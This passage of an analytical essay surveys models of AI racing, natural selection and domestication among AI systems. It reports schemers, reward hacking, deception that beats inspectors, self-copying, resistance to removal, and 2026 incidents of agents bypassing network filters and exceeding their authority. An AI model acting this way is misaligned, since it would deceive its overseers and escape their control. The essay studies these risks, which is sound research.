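Hendrycks contrasts two imagined futures that differ in the number of developers. In the optimistic one, a single trustworthy company sells its AI so cheaply that nobody builds a rival, and its researchers' intentions shape nearly all advanced systems. In the other, many companies adapt their own agents, and the less scrupulous ones give theirs weaker limits. He considers the optimistic future highly improbable, and an industry as concentrated as one with nine to twenty equal firms looks more like the competitive one. But a single developer would also be dangerous, because nobody could compare its systems with a rival's, and any fault it missed would be in nearly every advanced system.

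### Firms that need ever fewer people

The trait that spreads among companies could be how little they rely on people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist and none is in charge. In one version of his story:

1. Competing software companies sell tools that help managers run their firms, and managers soon let the tools do most of the job.
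2. The most automated firms decide and negotiate faster, so they win business from the others.
3. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until together they can operate without any other suppliers. Critch calls this a production web.
4. People come to depend on the web for basic needs. When they realise that its goals don't include their welfare, they can no longer shut it down, and it gradually uses up what they need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

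In Critch's story, competition pushes firms to automate, and nobody builds a hostile machine. A manager who refuses to automate loses customers to one who agrees, so refusing removes one firm but doesn't stop the trend. Critch calls such a process agent-agnostic because it reaches the same result whichever firms carry it out.

Critch's spiral depends on its second step, and *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines, shows when that step would hold. In the model, a firm can grow only as large as its workers' coordination allows. If machines coordinate better than people, a growing firm shifts towards machines, which improves its coordination and lets it grow further. If people still coordinate better, it shifts towards people. Machines that are good at individual tasks but coordinate worse than people therefore wouldn't set off the spiral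 through growth, though firms might still buy more of them for other reasons.

The last step is the least convincing. Firms have owners who want to stay alive, and owners can give orders, sell shares or ask for laws. Critch's argument works only if they lose either the power to intervene or the understanding that they should. This could happen if each owner saw only a profitable firm while thousands of firms together caused the damage, as with pollution. But governments have restricted many profitable kinds of pollution, usually late and incompletely, so Critch would have to explain why they would fail entirely this time.

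### Races with more teams

Critch's firms compete indefinitely, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race for one large prize, in which skipping safety work saves time. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

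A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much each minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

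The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Strong enmity (e = 1, μ = 2): 2 teams | 5 teams | Milder enmity, skill matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 6): 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
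| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, in which case the probability of disaster falls from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams then take risks, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win. Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

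In Han and colleagues' model, strategies spread by imitation. A safe company pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a faster speed v but loses everything with probability p. If the final prize is large and near, it outweighs all other income, and the model gives two simple conditions.

Two unsafe companies reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones but keep it with probability 1 − p, so both companies would do better if both were safe when p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

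If the prize per round for two safe companies is set at 1, each gets ½. A safe company gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets (1 − p)v against a safe rival and (1 − p)v/2 against an unsafe one. If companies meet both kinds of rival equally often, safety spreads only if ½ is greater than (1 − p) × 3v/2, so p must exceed 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5, companies are better off being safe once the risk passes 33%, but safety spreads only above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone. In this range, unsafe development prevails although every company would prefer that all were safe. Adding teams doesn't change the lower limit but raises the upper one to 88% for three teams and 94% for five, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe company that takes the whole prize.

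If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more. Safe companies then do well at much lower risks, and the model sometimes produces too much caution instead of too little. But this considers only whether the companies are better off. If a disaster also hurt the public, safety would be worthwhile at risks below 33%.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a related race to more than two companies and has frontier language models play it. The models adopted extreme policies and were less diverse than people. If rival laboratories took strategic advice from such models, they might all make the same mistake.

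In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Laboratories move faster when they have more rivals, because each bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates and can take the prize from more competitors. In the main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

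Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. It persisted when Gan assumed instead that each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual laboratories sometimes slowed down as rivals joined, but the total risk still rose in every case from one laboratory to five.

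Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that racing isn't inevitable, even without a regulator. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself.

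Two firms that start level with safety research prefer pacing together to racing together if the danger is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. If α − β is 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, a danger of 10% a year is enough. But each firm may still be tempted to break away, so a shared preference for pacing doesn't guarantee that they will pace.

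In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals makes disaster more likely. These results are compatible because the models differ in when competitors can respond. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting corners in advance. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, and a firm that knows its rival will notice and react has less to gain from speeding up. AI companies seem closer to the second case, since they release models every few months and watch one another closely.

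### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when everyone's capability is public. The leading team's safety level in the model equals its lead divided by e, so a team with no lead takes no precautions, whereas Anthropic kept many others.

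Several pauses followed within months. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

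In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can stop, make repairs and start again, which models with a one-time choice of precautions can't represent. The pauses fit the model's prediction that firms hold back when the danger is high enough to threaten their own profits. But the companies may have had simpler motives. OpenAI had reason to stop even if it cared nothing about a shared catastrophe, because it couldn't safely run agents that kept escaping and it faced bad publicity and a Senate investigation. None of the pauses lasted long enough to show whether a company would accept falling well behind its competitors. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a successor within two months.

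On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies and cooperation among countries. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh note that other leaders voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter in favour of tools for pacing AI. They also cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

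Anthropic's positions against pausing alone and for slowing down together are consistent in Gan's model. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule binds all three to that level, the chance falls to 6%. A laboratory that believed something like this would see little benefit in stopping alone. The argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and the company's statements alone aren't enough to tell which motive is at work.

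The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. More safety work could still reduce the danger. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories also put more into capabilities research.

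The accord is also voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long term. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which builds on Han and colleagues' model, suggests one reason for doubt. It reports that commitments greatly reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone when companies that break them face a penalty. Anthropic changed its pledge openly, but it faced no formal penalty. A competitor could reasonably conclude that a laboratory will drop a pledge to pause once it becomes too hard to keep.

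## The argument that selection favours selfish systems, and the reply from domestication

When competition leads companies to drop pledges and checks, people have less control over which AI systems spread. Hendrycks expects natural selection to play a larger role then, and to favour systems that spread at human expense. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that breeders can select for obedience.

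### Two premises and a conclusion

Hendrycks builds his argument on two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures and leaves people less choice over which designs survive.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

If both are true, the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. Hendrycks (2024) goes further in lecture slides and calls some misalignment inevitable under natural selection.

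Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an organism's or system's own information, often at the expense of others, and it requires no motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate sooner with their mother, so a gene for sparing all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks applies the same standard to software, and says an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly.

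By that standard a tractor is selfish too. Such a broad definition makes the second premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming. The disasters that Hendrycks fears require something narrower, such as systems that deceive their owners or resist removal. He suggests three ways in which such systems could spread:

- An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will do better than one with the rule "never break the law" whenever an undetected offence pays.
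- A system that is hard to remove will outlast one that its owner can easily switch off.
- An agent that acquires money, permissions and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

The second is the most convincing because a system can become indispensable without any cunning. Banks, for example, still run decades-old programs because replacing them is expensive and risky.

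Hendrycks also describes a feedback loop in which systems that resist removal reduce human control, and weaker control lets selection favour such systems even more. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and the original developers' intentions hardly matter. He thinks one careful company can't prevent this, because less careful companies will build agents that outcompete its own.

His historical evidence for the first premise begins with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue followed rules that people could read. Later systems learned for themselves, and even their developers don't fully understand how they work. Developers gave up transparency for better performance, so competition can remove a safety property that people value. But an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish, and the commercial record since then is mixed. OpenAI withdrew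 a flattering model within days and shelved another that exceeded its authority.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

Animals often help one another, but Hendrycks argues that each of the main explanations for altruism in nature may not hold between AI and humans, so evolved AI systems might not help people.

Kinship is one explanation. A gazelle that shrieks when it sees a lion draws attention to itself, but it warns relatives that carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition under which such help spreads:

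r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. A gene for helping siblings therefore spreads if the recipient gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper gives up. Between an AI system and a person, r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping. Hendrycks remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

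Two instances running from the same weights have a relatedness (r) of 1, so kin selection would favour any help between them that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. This could make AI systems loyal to one another in ways that harm people.

Unrelated animals can also trade favours. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. If an animal loses c by doing a favour and gains b when the favour is returned, trading benefits it when the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b. If it loses 1 and gains 4, the chance must be above 25%. Reputation works similarly, but the return comes from others who have heard about the help.

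Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect people only while they have something to offer. Once human help is worth less to an AI system than what the system gives up to get it, c/b exceeds 1, and cooperation leaves the system worse off however many times they meet again. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, with whom they have no strong reciprocal relationship.

But people can offer more than their labour. They own the power stations, chip factories and bank accounts that AI systems depend on, and their writing helps keep later models from losing variety. AI systems would have a reason to cooperate for as long as people controlled these things. The dispute is about how long that will be, so appealing to reciprocity doesn't settle it.

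Group selection is a third explanation. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. For this to protect people, groups of humans and AI would have to outcompete groups of AI alone. Hendrycks doubts that mixed groups would win once AI surpasses people at every mental task, and compares them to a jury of adults and toddlers. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack outsiders without mercy.

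Finally, very intelligent systems might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if three claims were all true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems will act on them. If each claim had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%.

### Selection within a training run

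Hendrycks mainly considers competition among finished systems. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research apply similar reasoning to the training of a single system in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They describe a network as containing cognitive patterns, such as motives and habits of thought. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it causes earns reward, so the patterns that end up controlling the system should be those that cause behaviour that leads training to keep them.

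Systems with very different motives can pass this test. A coding agent whose reward depends on automatic checks might write code that passes them in order to do what the user asked, or to get the reward itself. It might also be a "schemer", which writes good code during training in order to gain influence after its release.

If some of the checks have loopholes, an agent that wants reward or later influence will exploit them and earn more than an agent that doesn't exploit them because it wants to do what the user asked. Faulty rewards can therefore select against the motive the developer wanted. They could also produce a mix of several drives that together earn a high reward.

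If rewards don't distinguish between the motives, the outcome depends on which motives were likely to arise. Some may be simpler, or more common in the human text the AI system first trained on. Nobody can yet measure these odds well, so this account doesn't establish that selfish motives are likely. But it describes how they could arise within one training run, without any rival companies. It also complicates the comparison with domestic animals, because a developer who controls every reward and every copy may get good behaviour without the motive that would make it last.

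### People as breeders

A Labrador is gentle with its owner's children because people kept and bred gentle dogs, not because of kinship. Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives and institutions than about natural altruism, but he treats incentives and institutions as ways of resisting evolution, whereas Boudry and Friederich treat them as part of the selection that AI systems undergo.

They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He argues that it applies to AI because AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but the selective breeding of domestic animals meets them too. His evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from animals such as lions and cuckoos, whose breeding nobody controls, so it is weak evidence of what breeders will produce.

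This is a good objection to any argument that infers selfishness directly from Lewontin's conditions. But Hendrycks also claims in his first premise that competition weakens human choice. If he is right, selection among AI systems will become more like selection in the wild, even though it begins like the breeding of domestic animals.

Boudry and Friederich use a scale that Godfrey-Smith developed in 2009 to separate typical cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. Typical cases have accurate but imperfect copying, and success depends on an individual's own features more than on luck. Small changes also tend to have small effects, so a population can improve step by step. On several other measures, AI systems are further from the typical case:

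| Feature | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI systems, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate changes, some of them large |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From parents, rivals and older systems |
| Selection | Blind | By developers, customers and regulators |
| Reproduction | Under the organisms' own control | Under human control |

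They consider the role of intelligent selectors the most important difference, and this seems right. The mixed inheritance of AI systems is less reassuring, because mixed inheritance helps antibiotic resistance spread in bacteria.

The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test, dogs on a breeding farm are domesticated, while house cats are only partly so because most choose their own mates. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, which selects strongly against aggression. In the same way, developers can refuse to copy an AI system that shows signs of deceit or power-seeking.

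But a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs for viciousness, and that an army could breed AI systems for killing. An AI weapon that obeys its commanders perfectly would count as domesticated in their sense.

### Can a harsh market favour safety?

Competition doesn't have to make a product more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for customers. Passengers want to be safe, so airlines publicise their safety records and investigate accidents. When a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures it exposed led to costly legal settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the amount of energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competition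 to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

Both examples support the claim that markets can favour safety if customers demand it, regulators enforce it and companies pay for accidents. These conditions hold less well for AI. Plane crashes are hard to miss, but a customer may never learn that an agent left something out of its report. Investigators could also study each crash and improve the next aircraft, but learning from failures wouldn't help if the first serious failure of an AI system were irreversible.

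Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. First, AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail. They answer that this also means many rounds of testing and many human selectors, so wide use gives no particular reason to expect selfishness. Second, developers don't understand the inner workings of their systems. But for most of history breeders didn't understand heredity either, and they still produced tame animals.

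Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders' new potato varieties sometimes turned out, unexpectedly, to be poisonous. But being poisonous doesn't mean that a potato is trying to spread.

A system that understands how people select it might also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be selfish to deceive people for its own benefit, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

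The first reply only partly succeeds, because selection can spread a trait it didn't create. If training sometimes produces a selfish motive, as Mallen and Shlegeris think it could, tests that remove only the obvious cases would let the well-hidden ones become more common. The second reply is harder to answer, because nobody has shown such a build-up across generations of commercial models.

### What happens if systems go feral

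Domestic animals go feral when they escape human control and breed for themselves. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could do the same by copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and would resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would gravely endanger human societies. They can't rule out that a malicious group might do this deliberately, or that someone might release such systems by accident.

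Even then, they argue, evolution might not be blind. Highly intelligent systems could plan their own improvement instead of leaving it to chance, so natural selection would matter less as intelligence increased. This may be correct, but it offers people little comfort. Domestication was reassuring because humans did the choosing, whereas here AI systems would choose for their own purposes.

Escaped systems would at least start with the traits that people had given them. A reader's comment on Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes this point with feral dogs, which still behave much more like pets than like wolves. How long these traits lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered survival outside human control.

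### The exchange in PNAS

In an article on evolvable AI published on 20 April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubted that domestication would keep AI under control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explained in its announcement that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at opening gates. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make them better at deceiving people and escaping.

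They added that harm doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any. They also warned that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If each round of a clean-up destroys 99% of the ordinary copies of a self-spreading program but only half the copies of a resistant variant, a variant that starts as one copy in 10,000 will make up 0.5% of the survivors after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three.

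Boudry replied in Quillette on 19 May, at greater length on his website, and in a condensed letter to PNAS. He accepted the point about resistance but denied that current methods were bringing AI close to feral evolution. He noted that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, depends on tests that people chose.

He also denied that ability brings a desire to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

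The chess comparison is weak because a chess program deals only with positions on a board. A general agent works with passwords, files and people, so it practises skills that an escape would require. Unwanted behaviour can also arise without deliberate programming or thousands of generations in the wild, as it did when GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority. Exceeding a task's limits isn't a drive for dominance, but it shows that developers can get behaviour they didn't choose.

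Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagreed with Boudry about open-weight models. They thought that easy copying by thousands of users looked more like ecology than farming. Boudry replied that thousands of independent breeders also produced the medieval varieties of crops. He argued that because people want different things, their choices should pull AI in different directions and make it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

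That works for traits on which people disagree. But nearly everyone wants an agent that finishes its tasks, so any trait that goes along with finishing tasks could spread under most breeders at once. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that such side effects can be large. A market that charged agents only for the length of their output also reduced their accuracy from 37% to 10%, although the side effect in this case was inaccuracy rather than selfishness.

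Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warned that downstream users might select for addictive behaviour or the ability to evade filters. Boudry compared this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm is real but comes from human greed rather than blind evolution. This part of the dispute is mostly about the meaning of "selfish", since an addictive chatbot is selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense whether or not a company intended it. Whether the harm comes from greed or blind evolution matters more for remedies, because a regulator can fine a company that breeds harmful systems but not a program that copies itself.

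### The reply and Boudry's answer

Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also thought that making systems more useful tends to make them less controllable. Given the stakes, they invoked the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

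Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precaution can also cause harm. He blamed exaggerated fears of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he accepted that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify special caution, and he supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as the other side does.

They disagree more deeply about deception. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot may appear to be in love. In biology, deceivers gain at others' expense, and genes for successful deception become more common. Boudry argues that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone.

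This is roughly true of a single instance but not of a lineage, because a model that passes tests by concealing a fault can leave more successors than one that reveals it. Boudry replies that laboratories retrain models when they discover deception. They do, but retraining penalises only the deception they discover, so successful deception still has an advantage.

*Instrumental succession* (2026) supports Boudry's more general warning against treating AI systems as if they were animals. Human goals developed through evolution, in which reproduction came first, whereas engineers built AI systems for other purposes. A capable system therefore need not care about its own survival, although its lineage can persist even if it doesn't.

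### Rare failures, computer worms and self-copying

The argument about rare failures is strong because tests cannot easily rule such failures out. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, a developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After ten thousand tests without a failure, the system could still fail as often as once in about 3,300 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million such tests, under conditions that match real use.

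Boudry is right that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour. But a dog that bites without warning harms one household, whereas every instance of a faulty model carries the same fault.

A fault that appears once in a million uses hardly affects how often people copy the model, so selection will neither spread it nor remove it. Rare failures therefore support the claim that breeders have limited control, but not the claim that selection will make uncontrolled traits selfish.

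Boudry uses computer viruses and worms as evidence about feral systems, calling them a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s and now involves billions of machines. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before the damage became catastrophic.

His own paper with Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, weakens this evidence. It classes most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because their copies don't vary, and human programmers write most new strains. The record therefore mainly shows how human attackers fare against human defenders, and is weaker evidence about programs that could invent new methods of attack and pass them on. A large AI model, though, needs powerful chips and a lot of storage, so it is easier to notice than a worm hidden in a tiny file.

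Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is a low standard of safety, since the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people without wiping them out. Parasites also need living hosts, and AI systems might eventually stop needing people. Boudry acknowledges humans as one exception, since they exterminated several species of large animals. He answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI on the human side, which helps only if those defenders are capable and loyal.

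Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI agents have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. An ecosystem scenario would also require heritable variation and lasting survival outside human control. The reports make this scenario more plausible but don't show that it has started.

Readers of Boudry's essay raised the attack on Hugging Face as a further counterexample. The agents acted outside human authority, so calling AI fully domesticated overstates it. But disobedience alone doesn't make a system feral. A dog that runs off and bites a neighbour is still domesticated if its owner decides whether it breeds.

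### Humans and AI as one unit

Both sides of this debate treat humans and AI as separate populations, but the biologist Paul Rainey suggests that the two could merge into one unit of selection. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he compares this possibility with earlier transitions in which independent organisms became parts of a larger one. A later article by Rainey and Hochberg, described in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, uses the example of two microbes that fused and gave rise to complex cells. The institute calls the idea speculative.

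A merger in this sense requires more than dependence. A person and an AI system would have to reproduce together, with children receiving a copy of their parents' AI, and these pairs would have to differ in ways that affected how many descendants they left. Selection could then favour AI that helped its family, because the AI would spread only if the family did. This would avoid Hendrycks's objection to group selection if the AI couldn't leave and spread on its own.

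Today's AI is far from meeting these conditions. Children don't inherit their parents' chatbots, and millions of unrelated people use the same model. Companies also copy models much faster than families have children, so a system's fitness depends far more on its customers than on their descendants.

A merger would not necessarily be good for people either. The German science news service idw quotes the observation that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". The microbes that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, can no longer live independently. Humans could lose their independence in the same way if they merged with a much more capable AI.

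## Mathematical models of which traits spread

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had argued only in words. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%, and Cowen wanted a mathematical model to support such a high figure. He wrote that the model should allow for human choice, because people recommend and reproduce the AI systems that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. It should also allow for contracts. Economists have long studied how employers can set pay so that employees work well without supervision, and Cowen thought people could use similar terms with AI.

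Three models from 2026 include at least some of what he asked for. Their results differ mainly because of their assumptions about whether helping people gives an AI system an advantage.

### AI systems that design their successors

Harris supposes that AI systems write the next generation of programs, while people set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. People don't control what the new programs will be like.

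Later mutations can reverse a mutation in DNA, but a program that redesigns itself is unlikely to return to an earlier version because there are so many possible programs. The number that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree that branches forever and never leads back to an earlier program. Each branch has a probability that depends on the parent program, and each program has a fitness.

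Even in ordinary biology, the fittest type doesn't always win, because its offspring may be worse. Suppose two traits determine fitness, and the best combination has a fitness of 10 but a typical mutation is enough to spoil it. Organisms near this narrow peak multiply by 3.8 per generation, according to Harris's formula. A second combination has a fitness of 6 but tolerates changes five times as large. Organisms near it multiply by 4.9 and take over. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses support it.

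Harris measures the long-run success of self-designing AI by a lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over a very long time. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but can only design successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. One copy of A has three descendants in every later generation, while one copy of B has 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375. B's descendants therefore outnumber A's from the third generation and make up 95% of the total by the tenth. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, but a developer who chose between them on current performance would pick A.

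No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. When all the exponents exist, evolution works by eliminating branches whose exponents have dropped below that of the original program. Such a branch may flourish for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to zero.

Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, fitness falls in every generation whatever people do, because they have nothing to choose between. In the Price equation, all of this change comes from transmission. Harris points out that even a capable system might design worse successors, because a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards a much better design.

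### Keeping copies of what works

Harris finds that fitness does rise under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself.

If there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, average fitness approaches that limit even when the chance η is small. Suppose η is 1% and a program with a fitness of 9 appears. Its locked copies multiply ninefold in every generation, even if its other successors are useless. Anything that multiplies more slowly becomes an ever smaller part of the population, until a better program appears and its locked copies take over in turn.

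A weaker condition requires only that a share η of each program's successors be at least as fit as their parent. This guarantees a minimum growth rate. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 20, the population at least doubles per generation in the long run. But average fitness can keep fluctuating, because nothing preserves the best designs exactly.

AI developers come close to locking when they store old weights, but a stored model meets the condition only if people keep giving it as much computing power as before. GPT-4o, for example, lost fitness when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT, even though its design was preserved.

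The guarantee also fails if fitness has no upper limit. Suppose each new record-breaking program produces 10% locked copies, 1% still better programs and 89% complete failures. If each record is far enough above the last, the newest program's successors always vastly outnumber all older programs, so nearly 89% of the population are failures at any time, even though average fitness rises without limit.

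High fitness also doesn't guarantee that systems are good for people. If expected usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and both are bounded, average usefulness under locking settles at whatever level corresponds to maximum fitness. This result is no longer reassuring if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because even an extremely rare type could do enormous harm.

### When deception pays

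Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from capability and one from deceiving the people who hand out computing power. He assumes that the two parts add up and evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under locking, with a limit on fitness, capability and deception both rise to the highest levels that programs can reach.

For example, suppose one design scores 10 for capability and 0 for deception, and another scores 9 and 2. Their fitness values are 10 and 11. If each starts with half the population and copies itself exactly, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. After ten generations the ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, and the deceptive design has 72% of the population. People would believe that their systems had improved, because average fitness has risen from 10.5 to about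 10.7, even though average capability has fallen from 9.5 to about 9.3.

In Harris's full model, this loss of capability would be temporary but the deception would remain, because some program would eventually combine the capability of 10 with the deception of 2.

The result holds only if deception still adds to fitness after people have checked for it. If inspectors catch each deceptive copy with a fixed probability and give the ones they catch no computing power, deception stops being an advantage once that probability exceeds 9.1%. This supports Boudry's point that laboratories can select against deception. But if inspectors caught 20% of crude deceivers and only 5% of subtle ones, the crude type's fitness would fall to 8.8 and the subtle type's to 10.45, which is still higher than the honest design's.

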